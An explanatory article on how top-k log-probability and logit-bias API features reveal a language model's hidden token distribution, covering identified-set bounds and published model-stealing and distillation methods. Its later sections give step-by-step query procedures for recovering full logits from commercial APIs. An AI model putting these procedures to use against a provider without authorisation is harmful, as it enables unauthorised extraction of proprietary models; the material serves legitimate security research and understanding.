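# Top-k log-probability APIs as partial white-box access for distillation

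## What a language model computes and what an API returns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a prompt and gets text back. Some APIs also list a few likely alternatives to each token, with their log-probabilities, and some let the customer make specific tokens more or less likely to be selected.

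*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, suggests using log-probabilities for autocomplete and for flagging classifications where the top two labels have nearly equal probabilities. Log-probabilities also interest anyone who wants to copy the model through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), ideally from the teacher's probabilities. The top few log-probabilities provide some of those. How much they reveal about the model depends on how it turns a prompt into a token.

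### From prompt to token

Suppose a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens (mat, sofa, floor, roof and moon) receives the prompt "The cat sat on the". The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector $g$, whose length is the hidden dimension $h$. In this example, $h$ is 2 and $g$ is (2, 1). Real models have larger vocabularies and hidden dimensions. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary size $V$ of 151,936. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it for most of their experiments in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*.

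The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by the output projection matrix $W$, which has one row of $h$ weights for each token. The results are the logits, one raw score per token:

$$z = Wg$$

If the row for mat is (1, 1), its logit is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. Let the rows for sofa, floor, roof and moon be (1.5, −1), (0, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1.5, 1); their logits are then 2, 1, 0 and −2. (Five logits computed from two numbers cannot take every combination of values, a restriction that the attacks on $W$ exploit.)

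The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{z_u}}$$

For the toy model the total is 31.33, so "mat" gets a probability of 20.09/31.33, or 64%. The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero when the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The last column of the table is for the logit bias experiment described below.

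| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability with +10 on moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.641 | −0.445 | −5.010 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.236 | −1.445 | −6.010 |
| floor | 1 | 0.087 | −2.445 | −7.010 |
| roof | 0 | 0.032 | −3.445 | −8.010 |
| moon | −2 | 0.004 | −5.445 | −0.010 |

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. Adding 7, for example, multiplies each exponential and their sum by $e^7$, which cancels when we divide. Log-probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits (mat is exactly 1 higher than sofa in both columns) but not their absolute values.

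Most systems choose each token at random according to the probabilities, because always taking the most likely one gives generic and often repetitive text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The toy model would choose "mat" about 64 times in 100. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a $T$ above 1 spreads it more evenly. After choosing a token, the system appends it to the prompt and repeats the whole computation. A 500-token answer thus comes from 500 distributions, and a customer who gets only text sees one draw from each.

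### What top-2 log-probabilities and a logit bias reveal

Suppose the toy model sits behind an API that returns the top 2 log-probabilities. The user receives mat at −0.445 and sofa at −1.445. Exponentiating gives 0.641 and 0.236, which add up to a head mass of 0.877. Since all probabilities sum to 1, the tail mass is 0.123. The user does not learn the individual probabilities of floor, roof and moon, which make up that tail.

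OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of the company's API reference, includes a sample reply in the same form. For the first token of a greeting, it lists log-probabilities of −0.317 for "Hello" and −1.319 for "Hi". These correspond to probabilities of 72.8% and 26.7%, which leaves less than half a percent for the rest of the vocabulary. At each of the eight remaining positions, the top token has a probability above 95%. A few log-probabilities can evidently cover almost all of the probability mass when the distribution is this concentrated.

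Logit bias is an input to the API. The user specifies a token and a number $B$, and the API adds $B$ to that token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. On a help page, it uses −100 on "time" to stop a model from completing "Once upon a" with that word, and +5 on "microwave" to encourage that word in advice on reheating soup.

In the toy model, a bias of +10 on moon raises its logit from −2 to 8. The softmax total rises from 31 to 3,012, moon gets 99% of the probability, and every other token's log-probability falls by 4.566. The top 2 are now moon at −0.010 and mat at −5.010, so the API returns a token that was hidden in the previous query. The user can also undo the effect of the bias. Moon is now 5 above mat, and subtracting the bias of 10 puts it 5 below, which matches the original logits.

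This is possible because of the order in which the API does things. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the reply as

$$\text{reply} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\log \mathrm{softmax}(Wg + b)\big)$$

where $b$ holds $B$ for each token the user chose and zero for the others. The bias goes in first, the normalisation comes next, and only then does the API pick the $k$ entries to show.

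### Distillation

In ordinary training, the only target at each position is the token that came next. The loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave that token. Text distillation uses the same loss on text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher emitted "mat" where "sofa" was a plausible alternative, the training data contain only "mat".

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trained the student on the teacher's probabilities instead, which it called soft targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. An image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Ratios like these reflect how the model generalises.

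The usual loss today is the KL divergence, which *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) writes out for a single position, with $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} p(v)\,\big(\log p(v) - \log q(v)\big)$$

The forward KL divergence between teacher and student is zero when the two distributions agree, and it penalises the student most for giving little probability to a token the teacher favours. The trainer averages it over all positions in a text, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes. Full-logit distillation trains the student on this divergence summed over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens, which needs $V$ numbers from the teacher at every position, whereas a top-$k$ record holds only $k$ tokens and their values.

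To see the difference from text distillation, suppose a half-trained student for the toy model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.065 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Hinton and colleagues show that at temperature 1 the gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit is $q - p$, the student's probability minus the target's. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient.

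| Token | Student | Teacher | Gradient, teacher's probabilities | Gradient, text with mat | Gradient, text with sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.641 | −0.141 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.236 | +0.064 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.087 | +0.013 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| roof | 0.05 | 0.032 | +0.018 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.004 | +0.046 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

If the target is the teacher's probabilities, training raises "mat" a little and pushes "moon" down more than twice as hard as "roof", because the student had given "moon" more than eleven times the teacher's probability. Training on text pushes "roof" and "moon" down equally, because the data include only the token the teacher produced. About one time in four, that token would have been "sofa", and training would have pushed "mat" down.

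Averaged over many draws at the same position, the text gradients converge to $q - p$. Enough draws would therefore give the student the same information, but a training text normally has only one per position, so the student has to learn from noisy gradients. Hinton and colleagues likewise write that soft targets give more information per training case and less variance in the gradient, provided the targets have high entropy, meaning that the teacher spreads its probability across tokens. When the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to one token, training on the soft target is nearly the same as training on the emitted token.

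"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports early evidence from networks that classified handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, the student's training images included no 3s. After a single bias term was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

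Hinton and colleagues ran the 74-error experiment at a temperature of 20. Raising the temperature gives the tail more of the probability. In the toy model, the three unlikely tokens hold 12% of the probability at $T$ = 1 and 30% at $T$ = 2. A trainer who has only the top 2 log-probabilities cannot compute the distribution at $T$ = 2, because normalizing it requires every logit. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues considered the value of very negative logits an empirical question. These logits might be mostly noise, since the teacher's training hardly constrains them, or they might hold useful knowledge. Intermediate temperatures worked best for students much too small to absorb everything the teacher had learned, which suggested that ignoring the most negative logits can help.

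### Levels of access

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) defines a model as white-box if users can download it and run it locally, and black-box if they can only query it. The APIs discussed here fall between the two, so the access they give is called grey-box. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) gives a finer scale of access for classifiers, from the label alone through top-$k$ scores to all logits. For language models, the scale also needs a step for logit bias and a final step for the weights.

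| Access | What the user can see at each position | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The user sees the one token that the model emitted. | mat |
| Log-probability of the emitted token | The user also sees how likely that token was. | mat, −0.445 |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The user sees the k likeliest tokens with their log-probabilities, and can work out the tail mass. | mat, −0.445; sofa, −1.445 |
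| Top-k with logit bias | The user can bring tokens of their own choosing into the top k and read off their log-probabilities too. | moon, −0.010; mat, −5.010 |
| All logits | The user sees the score of every token in the vocabulary. | 3, 2, 1, 0, −2 |
| Held weights | The user sees every parameter and every intermediate result, for any input they care to run. | W, g and all earlier layers |

The boundaries between levels of access are less sharp than a table suggests. Someone with text-only access can estimate token probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers, although "moon" would appear only about once in 230 tries. An API that returns log-probabilities may also withhold some of them. In OpenAI's interface, an emitted token outside the 20 most likely gets the placeholder −9999 instead of its log-probability.

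Access to all logits is mostly a theoretical reference point. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that offered it and used it as a step towards their attack. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) suppose that providers withhold full outputs chiefly because they are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also because people could use them for distillation. At four bytes per logit, the full output of Qwen3-0.6B is about 600 kilobytes for every token generated.

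### Matching performance and matching outputs

How good a copy is depends on the copier's aim. The copier may only want a student that does some task as well as the teacher. A stricter aim is for the student to give the same output as the teacher on every input, even when the teacher is wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to build a copy whose outputs matched the target model's, whether or not the target was right. They counted how often the two differed, both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Their simplest attack uses the returned probabilities to solve for the parameters of a logistic regression. With $d$ input features, the model has $d+1$ unknown parameters, and each probability gives one equation, so about $d+1$ queries are enough. They copied one such model, which they had trained on Amazon's service, in 70 seconds with 650 queries. When an API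 returned only labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving.

Jagielski and colleagues called the two aims accuracy and fidelity, and noted that they conflict whenever the target is imperfect, because an accurate copy should correct the target's errors and a faithful one should repeat them. In their experiments with a large image classifier, students trained on its top 5 probabilities were about as accurate as students trained on all 1,000. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, though, leaves room for a much longer tail of lower-probability tokens.

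Fidelity was harder to get by training. On a small clothing-image dataset, a copy trained with the target's own random seeds, for both initial weights and data order, still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to hardware nondeterminism and concluded that getting an exact copy requires recovering the weights directly. Carlini and colleagues later used direct recovery against the last layer of commercial language models.

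A student language model can also closely match its teacher's output distribution without gaining a similar share of its skill. Nie and colleagues trained a student that closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence to its teacher but acquired little more than half of the teacher's added skill at school mathematics.

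## What the top k log-probabilities leave hidden

When the toy model's API returns "mat" at 0.641 and "sofa" at 0.236, the other three tokens share the remaining 0.123. The reply would be the same if "floor" had all of it, if "moon" did, or if the three split it evenly. Nie and colleagues call the set of all full distributions that fit a reply its identified set, a term from econometrics. The user can shrink this set only with further queries or outside knowledge about the model, not with more computation.

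To measure the size of the set, they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions, token by token:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v=1}^{V} |p(v) - q(v)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of tokens. If one candidate assigns the whole 0.123 to "floor" and another assigns it to "moon", the distance between them is (0.123 + 0.123) / 2 = 0.123. The diameter of the identified set is the largest distance between any two of its members.

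### Relative scores and normalised log-probabilities

The main theorem of Nie and colleagues concerns an API that returns only relative scores, meaning raw logits or log-probabilities shifted by an unknown constant. The user of such an API learns that "mat" is 1 above "sofa" but not how much probability the two have together. The diameter is then exactly

$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

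Here $K$ is the number of tokens the API returns, $A$ is the set of those tokens, and $\tau$ is the lowest logit among them. $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over the tokens in $A$, which is the head's part of the softmax total. Each of the $V-K$ hidden tokens has a logit of at most $\tau$, because otherwise it would be in the top $K$. The tail therefore contributes at most $(V-K)e^{\tau}$ to the softmax total. $U_K$ is the largest tail mass consistent with the reply, and anyone who knows the vocabulary size can compute $U_K$ from a single reply. For the toy model with $K$ = 2, $Z_A$ is 27.47 and the three hidden tokens contribute at most 3 × 7.39 = 22.17, so $U_K$ is 0.447.

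The proof is short. The relative scores fix the ratios within the head, so every compatible distribution consists of the same head, scaled down to leave room for a tail mass somewhere between 0 and $U_K$. Take two such distributions with tail masses $t$ and $s$. Their heads differ by $|t-s|$ in total, and their tails differ by at most $t+s$, which happens when they put their tail mass on different tokens. Half of $|t-s| + t + s$ is the larger of $t$ and $s$, so the distance cannot exceed $U_K$. Two distributions reach that limit: one with no tail at all, and one in which every hidden token is exactly as likely as the last token shown. (A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the first of these is a limit that real distributions approach.)

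With normalised log-probabilities, all compatible distributions have the same head and the same tail mass, and differ only in how they divide that mass among the hidden tokens. The diameter of the set of compatible distributions shrinks to the tail mass, as long as there are enough hidden tokens for two distributions to put that mass on entirely different tokens.

Two distributions with the same top k log-probabilities can still differ in the tail. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives its top five tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The head mass is 0.94 and the tail mass is 0.06. No hidden token can have a probability above 0.02, so at least three tokens must share the tail. If two candidate distributions each put the tail mass on three tokens, with none in common, the total variation distance between them is 0.06.

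Now suppose the API returns only the ratios between those five numbers. On a scale where the head still totals 0.94, each of the 99,995 hidden tokens could weigh as much as 0.02. Together they could weigh 1,999.9, and

$$U_K = \frac{1{,}999.9}{0.94 + 1{,}999.9} \approx 0.9995$$

At that extreme, the five visible tokens together have 0.05% of the probability, and the most likely one has 0.03% instead of 60%. A trained language model is unlikely to produce a distribution this flat after an ordinary prompt, but the ratios alone do not rule it out. Only one number is missing, the normaliser. A user who learned the absolute probability of any one visible token could calculate the other four, which would reduce the diameter from 0.9995 to 0.06.

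Commercial APIs are generally the easier case. Nie and colleagues write that many production APIs return normalised log-probabilities, and the sample reply in OpenAI's documentation has that form. For such an API, the tail mass is the right measure, and $U_K$ is only a loose upper bound. $U_K$ would matter if a provider returned raw logits or rescaled the top $k$ probabilities to sum to 1.

### How much probability the tail holds

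Nie and colleagues computed $U_K$ at 3,200 positions for a Qwen3-0.6B teacher they had fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column of the table is a bound on KL divergence, which the next part explains.

| K | Mean U_K | KL lower bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

Showing more tokens lowers $U_K$ slowly because the formula multiplies the weight of the last visible token by about 150,000. $U_K$ would fall to 0.5 at $K$ = 20 if the twentieth token had a probability of about seven in a million. Llama-3.2-1B, from a different model family, had a $U_K$ of 0.942 at $K$ = 20.

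The Qwen3 teacher's mean tail mass at $K$ = 20 was 0.176, so a normalised top-20 reply left an average of 18% of the probability unassigned. Relative scores would have left 91% undetermined.

Larger models often have much less probability in the tail. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* measured Qwen3-4B at 905 million positions in chat replies that included written-out reasoning. The top 15 tokens held at least 90% of the probability at 99.0% of positions, at least 95% at 97.9%, and at least 99% at 93.4%. Those shares imply a mean tail mass of no more than 0.023, about an eighth of what Nie and colleagues found with 20 tokens. Model size may not be the reason, because the texts also differed, and long reasoning traces probably contain many easily predicted tokens. Despite the low average, the top 15 tokens held less than 90% of the probability at about nine million positions.

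The probability outside the top k also depends on the model family. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B had a tail mass of 0.0216 outside its top 256 tokens, roughly the most that Qwen3-4B can have had outside its top 15. In the paper's comparison of five smaller models, the median probability outside the top 1,024 tokens was between 0.0004 and 0.0006 for two Qwen3 models, 0.002 for both Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and 0.012 for Gemma-3-4B.

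Raising $k$ beyond a dozen or so captures little additional probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) settled on $k$ = 16 after finding that the average probability covered by the top $k$ tokens levels off quickly. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the student's probabilities to choose which tokens to compare, and going from 16 tokens to 128 added at most 3.44 percentage points of the teacher's probability. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tokens in both the teacher's and the student's top $k$ carry 97% to 99% of each model's probability.

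### The error measured in KL divergence

Distillation usually minimises KL divergence, which can be large even when total variation distance is small. Nie and colleagues therefore also asked how small a user can keep the worst-case KL divergence when the API returns relative scores. The user sees the top $K$ and chooses a guess $q$ for the full distribution. An adversary then picks the distribution $p$ that maximises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ among those compatible with what the user saw.

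A lower bound follows from just two of the adversary's options, the same pair that sets the diameter. If the guess reserves a tail mass of $s$ and the true tail is empty, the error is at least $-\log(1-s)$, which grows with $s$. If the true tail is as large as possible, the user wants $s$ to be large. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, and the error at that point is

$$R_{\text{bin}} = \log\left(1 + U_K\,(1-U_K)^{(1-U_K)/U_K}\right)$$

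For small $U_K$, this is roughly $U_K/e$. At the measured mean $U_K$ of 0.908, it is 0.538 nats, about eight times the distance between the toy teacher and its half-trained student. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats, $U_K$ would have to be about 0.25 or less, far below every value in the table.

The bound is conservative. $R_{\text{bin}}$ approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats, as $U_K$ approaches 1, and never exceeds it. The true worst-case error can exceed log 2, because an adversary may also concentrate the tail probability on a few tokens instead of spreading it evenly. Nie and colleagues calculate that at a $U_K$ of 0.91, the worst-case error of the best guess is between 0.541 and 1.309 nats. Its exact value is an open problem.

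Normalised log-probabilities do not remove this problem. In the five-token example, the user can match the head exactly, so the whole error comes from the tail. A user who knows nothing about the hidden tokens has no better option than to spread the 0.06 evenly over 99,995 of them. If the truth is that three tokens have 0.02 each, the KL divergence is

$$0.06 \times \log\frac{0.02}{0.06/99{,}995} \approx 0.62$$

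An API reply can determine the distribution to within 0.06 in total variation and still leave a KL error of 0.62 nats in the worst case, where three tokens hold all the hidden probability. Guessing that this probability is spread evenly over the unlisted tokens gives those three almost none of it.

A copier can use a language model to estimate how probability is distributed among the tokens outside the top k, which should be much more accurate than spreading it evenly. Any decent language model can predict that "rug" is a more plausible continuation of "The cat sat on the" than a fragment of computer code. Worst-case bounds don't account for this knowledge, so they are a poor forecast of the error a well-informed copier would make.

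The analysis also covers only one position at a time. Nie and colleagues extend it to many positions, where the average worst-case error is the average of the worst-case errors at each position, but only if the user fixes all queries in advance and nothing connects the distributions. In a real model, the same weights produce every distribution, so the distributions are connected. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) studies one such connection. The last layer ties the probabilities of single tokens to a vector of limited dimension, and a similar low-dimensional structure describes the probabilities of longer continuations. A user could in principle combine replies from many prompts to narrow down what each reply leaves hidden.

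The proof also does not cover adaptive queries, in which the user chooses each prompt after seeing the previous reply, for instance by appending a sampled token and querying again. It does not cover APIs that accept a logit bias either, since the user can raise hidden tokens into the top $k$ and remove the ambiguity.

### Knowing the base model

Many teachers are fine-tuned versions of a model whose weights are public. A user who knows this base model can rule out some of the stranger tails. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin $\rho$. Each hidden logit is then at most $\tau$ or $z_{\text{ref}}(u) + \rho$, whichever is lower, where $z_{\text{ref}}(u)$ is the base model's logit for token $u$. Adding up the exponentials of these limits gives a total $C_R$, which replaces $(V-K)e^{\tau}$ in the formula:

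$$U_R = \frac{C_R}{Z_A + C_R} \le U_K$$

In the five-token example, suppose the base model gives the hidden tokens a total weight of 0.05, on the scale where the head weighs 0.94. With $\rho = 1$, each hidden token's weight could have grown by at most a factor of $e$, so the tail weighs at most 0.136 and $U_R$ is 0.126, far below 0.9995. With $\rho = 5$, the factor is 148 and $U_R$ rises to 0.89.

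For the Qwen3 mathematics teacher at $K$ = 20, knowledge of the base model reduced the mean from 0.908 to 0.492 with $\rho$ = 1, to 0.573 with $\rho$ = 2 and to 0.752 with $\rho$ = 5. But the smaller margins were wrong for this teacher. Nie and colleagues, who had the full logits, found that the largest shift at a position had a median of 4.25 and that even $\rho$ = 5 failed at 21% of positions. The fine-tuning had been intensive, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they consider the assumption suitable only for mild adaptation. An outside user cannot make this check, because top-$k$ replies show how far fine-tuning moved the visible tokens but not the hidden ones.

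Even the most optimistic figure, 0.492, is well above the 0.176 that normalised log-probabilities give without any assumption. When the tail mass is known, limits on individual tokens narrow the set of candidates further only if they are tight. If the limits in the example added up to 0.07, for a tail of 0.06, any two candidates would agree on most of the tail and differ by at most 0.01. With looser limits, the user could still make a sensible guess by dividing the tail in proportion to them.

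### Knowing the output projection matrix

The analysis so far treats the hidden logits as free to take any value below $\tau$. In a real model all $V$ logits come from a hidden vector of length $h$, and a user who knew $W$ could exploit that. In the toy model, "sofa" is 1 below "mat" and "floor" is 2 below it. With the rows of $W$ and a hidden vector $(a, b)$, these two facts become

$$0.5a - 2b = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -a = -2$$

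The solution is (2, 1), which is the true hidden vector. Multiplying it by $W$ gives the logits of "roof" and "moon", which the user never saw.

Three tokens were enough because $h$ is 2. In general, the relative scores of $k$ tokens give $k-1$ equations for $h$ unknowns, so the user needs $h+1$ tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on seven open models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. With at least $h+1$ tokens, the median KL divergence between the true and reconstructed distributions was below one millionth of a nat on all seven. Llama-3.1-8B has an $h$ of 4,096, so the user needs 4,097 tokens. Twenty tokens give only 19 equations, leaving the hidden vector free to vary in at least 4,077 directions. The tail mass from a normalised API adds only one more equation.

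A low hidden dimension does not necessarily tie the likeliest tokens to the others so closely that a few probabilities reveal much about the rest. A model with $h$ far below $V$ cannot produce every possible distribution, a limitation called the softmax bottleneck, but even a very small $h$ removes this limitation for the single likeliest token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a hidden dimension of 2 is enough to give the top token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, if the rows of $W$ are placed around a circle, a hidden vector that points at one row gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the vector raises the token's probability towards 1.

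Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the question to the top $m$ tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. They prove bounds showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for rather large $m$, and support this with experiments on random and trained matrices. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post about a related toy problem, outlines the argument for the case where the chosen tokens should be equally likely. The argument takes a random set of tokens and solves for a hidden vector that gives them all the same logit. With high probability every other token gets a lower logit, so scaling up the vector moves nearly all the probability onto the chosen set. The proof relies on some simplifying assumptions.

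Basri and Jacobs also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. The bottleneck therefore constrains the distribution as a whole, but it leaves a model considerable freedom over its most likely tokens. Even someone who knows $W$ can infer little about the tail from twenty probabilities. But a student with a much smaller hidden dimension than its teacher may still reproduce those twenty probabilities accurately, even if it cannot match the tail.

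## Recovering the full distribution with logit bias

A user who can set a logit bias can choose which tokens appear in the top $k$. By promoting a few hidden tokens in each query, the user can work through the whole vocabulary and recover the full distribution, which a single reply does not determine. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described how to do this, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues found cheaper and more precise methods. The main difficulty is undoing the bias's effect on the softmax total, which changes every log-probability in the reply.

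### Comparing hidden tokens with the top token

Let $R$ be the most likely token after some prompt, which the user finds with one unbiased query. The user then sends the same prompt again with a bias of $B$ on $k-1$ other tokens. If $B$ is large enough, those tokens take $k-1$ of the $k$ places in the reply. $R$ takes the last place, because it is still the highest of the unbiased tokens. For a biased token $i$ and for $R$, the API returns

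$$y_i = z_i + B - \log N' \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_R = z_R - \log N'$$

where $N'$ is the softmax total with the bias in place. The user doesn't know $N'$, but it is the same in both expressions and cancels when the user subtracts one from the other:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose $z_R$ = 5, $z_i$ = −2 and $B$ = 10. The bias raises token $i$ to 8, so its log-probability is 3 higher than that of $R$, whatever the rest of the vocabulary contributes to $N'$. Subtracting 10 gives −7, which is indeed −2 − 5. (Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign on $B$. With these numbers, their version gives $z_R - z_i$ as −13 instead of 7.)

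Each query reveals $k-1$ relative logits, so covering the whole vocabulary takes $V/(k-1)$ queries. For a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 25,000 queries with a top-5 API or about 5,300 with a top-20 API. The user can then set $z_R$ to 0 and apply the softmax to all the logits. Finlayson and colleagues compute each token's log-probability without the full list, by adding its relative logit to the log-probability of $R$ in the unbiased query. In the toy model, the biased query showed that moon's logit is 5 below mat's. Mat's unbiased log-probability was −0.445, so moon's is −5.445.

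The bias has to lift every chosen token above all the unbiased ones except $R$. OpenAI's limit of 100 is normally enough. Carlini and colleagues write that for most models, no token's logit was more than 100 below the top logit on the prompts they used.

They also found a way to read several positions with one query. They give one token, x, a large bias so that the model emits it repeatedly, and give four other tokens a smaller bias that brings them into the top 5 without displacing x. The API returns the log-probabilities of those four tokens with each x, and each x lengthens the prompt for the next position. At the time, gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to each query. With a one-token prompt, a ten-token reply therefore used 18 tokens and revealed 40 logits, while a one-token reply used 9 and revealed 4. However, the extra positions all follow a run of x's. They are still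 useful for attacking the output projection matrix, which works with almost any prompts, but not much use for distillation that needs distributions for ordinary text.

### Reading k tokens per query

The reference token takes up one of the $k$ places in every reply. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both derived a method that does without it and biases $k$ tokens at once. Let $P$ be the total probability of those tokens before the bias and $S$ their total probability in the reply. The bias multiplies their weights by $e^B$ and leaves all other weights alone, so the softmax total grows by a factor of

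$$D = 1 + (e^B - 1)P$$

In the reply, the chosen tokens have $S = e^B P/D$ and the others have $1 - S = (1-P)/D$. It follows that $1 - S + e^{-B}S = 1/D$, which gives the user $D$ from known quantities. If $p'_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the reply, its original probability is

$$p_i = p'_i\,e^{-B} D = \frac{p'_i\,e^{-B}}{1 - S + e^{-B}S}$$

This should take $V/k$ queries, or 20,000 in the example above. In practice the method is numerically unstable, because a large bias pushes $S$ so close to 1 that rounding loses most of the precision in $1 - S$.

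Suppose the user biases "roof" and "moon" by 10 in the toy model. The API returns probabilities of 0.8797 and 0.1191, leaving 0.0012 for the other three tokens. With exact values, the formula recovers the true probability of "roof", 0.0319. If the user rounds the two probabilities to 0.880 and 0.119, the remainder becomes 0.001 and the formula gives 0.0382, which is 20% too high. With $B$ = 20, the true remainder would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the gap between 1 and the next lower 32-bit floating-point number.

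A reference token avoids the problem. Its probability is just as small, but the API reports its logarithm directly, so the user need not calculate it by subtracting from 1. A smaller bias would also help, but some tokens might then not reach the top $k$. Carlini and colleagues mention two workarounds. Chiu's software openlogprobs starts with a low bias and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared, while Hayase and colleagues set the bias for each token from an estimate of its logit.

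The same algebra works when the user cannot fully control the biases or which tokens the API returns. Each returned log-probability gives a linear equation in the unknowns $e^{z_1}, \dots, e^{z_V}$. In general, $V-1$ such equations determine all the relative logits, and a user with more equations can fit them by least squares to gain precision.

### One log-probability and a bias of −1

Carlini and colleagues also considered an API far more restrictive than any they expected a provider to offer. It returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only biases of 0 or −1. The user can't make the API return a hidden token's log-probability, but lowering that token's logit by 1 still shifts a little of its probability to the top token.

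Let $N$ be the original softmax total and $p$ the probability of the hidden token $t$, so that its weight is $pN$. A bias of −1 divides this weight by $e$, and the total becomes $N + (1/e - 1)pN$. The logit of the top token stays the same, so its log-probabilities without and with the bias are

$$y_{\text{top}} = z_{\text{top}} - \log N$$

$$y'_{\text{top}} = z_{\text{top}} - \log N - \log\big(1 + (1/e - 1)\,p\big)$$

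Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\log(1 + (1/e-1)p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\exp(y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}) - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "moon" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.44452 to −0.44178. Applying the formula to this difference gives the correct probability for "moon", 0.0043. If the log-probabilities were rounded to three decimals, the result would be 0.0047.

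One extra query per token is enough to recover its probability, but the result is imprecise for rare tokens. Biasing a token with a probability of one in a billion shifts the top log-probability by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is lost to ordinary rounding. A larger bias magnifies the shift, and the formula holds for any bias $b$ if $e^b$ replaces $1/e$. Morris and colleagues use the same shift for an API that returns the top 2, where the original top token stays visible even after a large positive bias pushes another token above it.

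### Searching without log-probabilities

A user can recover the distribution with logit bias even if the API returns only text. At temperature 0, the model emits the token $R$ with the highest logit. If the user adds a bias $b$ to another token $i$, the output switches from $R$ to $i$ when $z_i + b$ exceeds $z_R$. The bias at which the output changes therefore equals $z_R - z_i$, and the user can find it by binary search.

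With $z_R$ = 5 and $z_i$ = −2, the output switches from $R$ to $i$ at a bias of 7. A user searching between 0 and 100 first tries 50, and the model emits $i$, so the logit difference is below 50. Biases of 25 and 12.5 also produce $i$, but 6.25 produces $R$. After eight queries, the user knows that the difference is between 6.64 and 7.03. Each further query halves the interval, and a precision of one millionth takes 27 queries in total.

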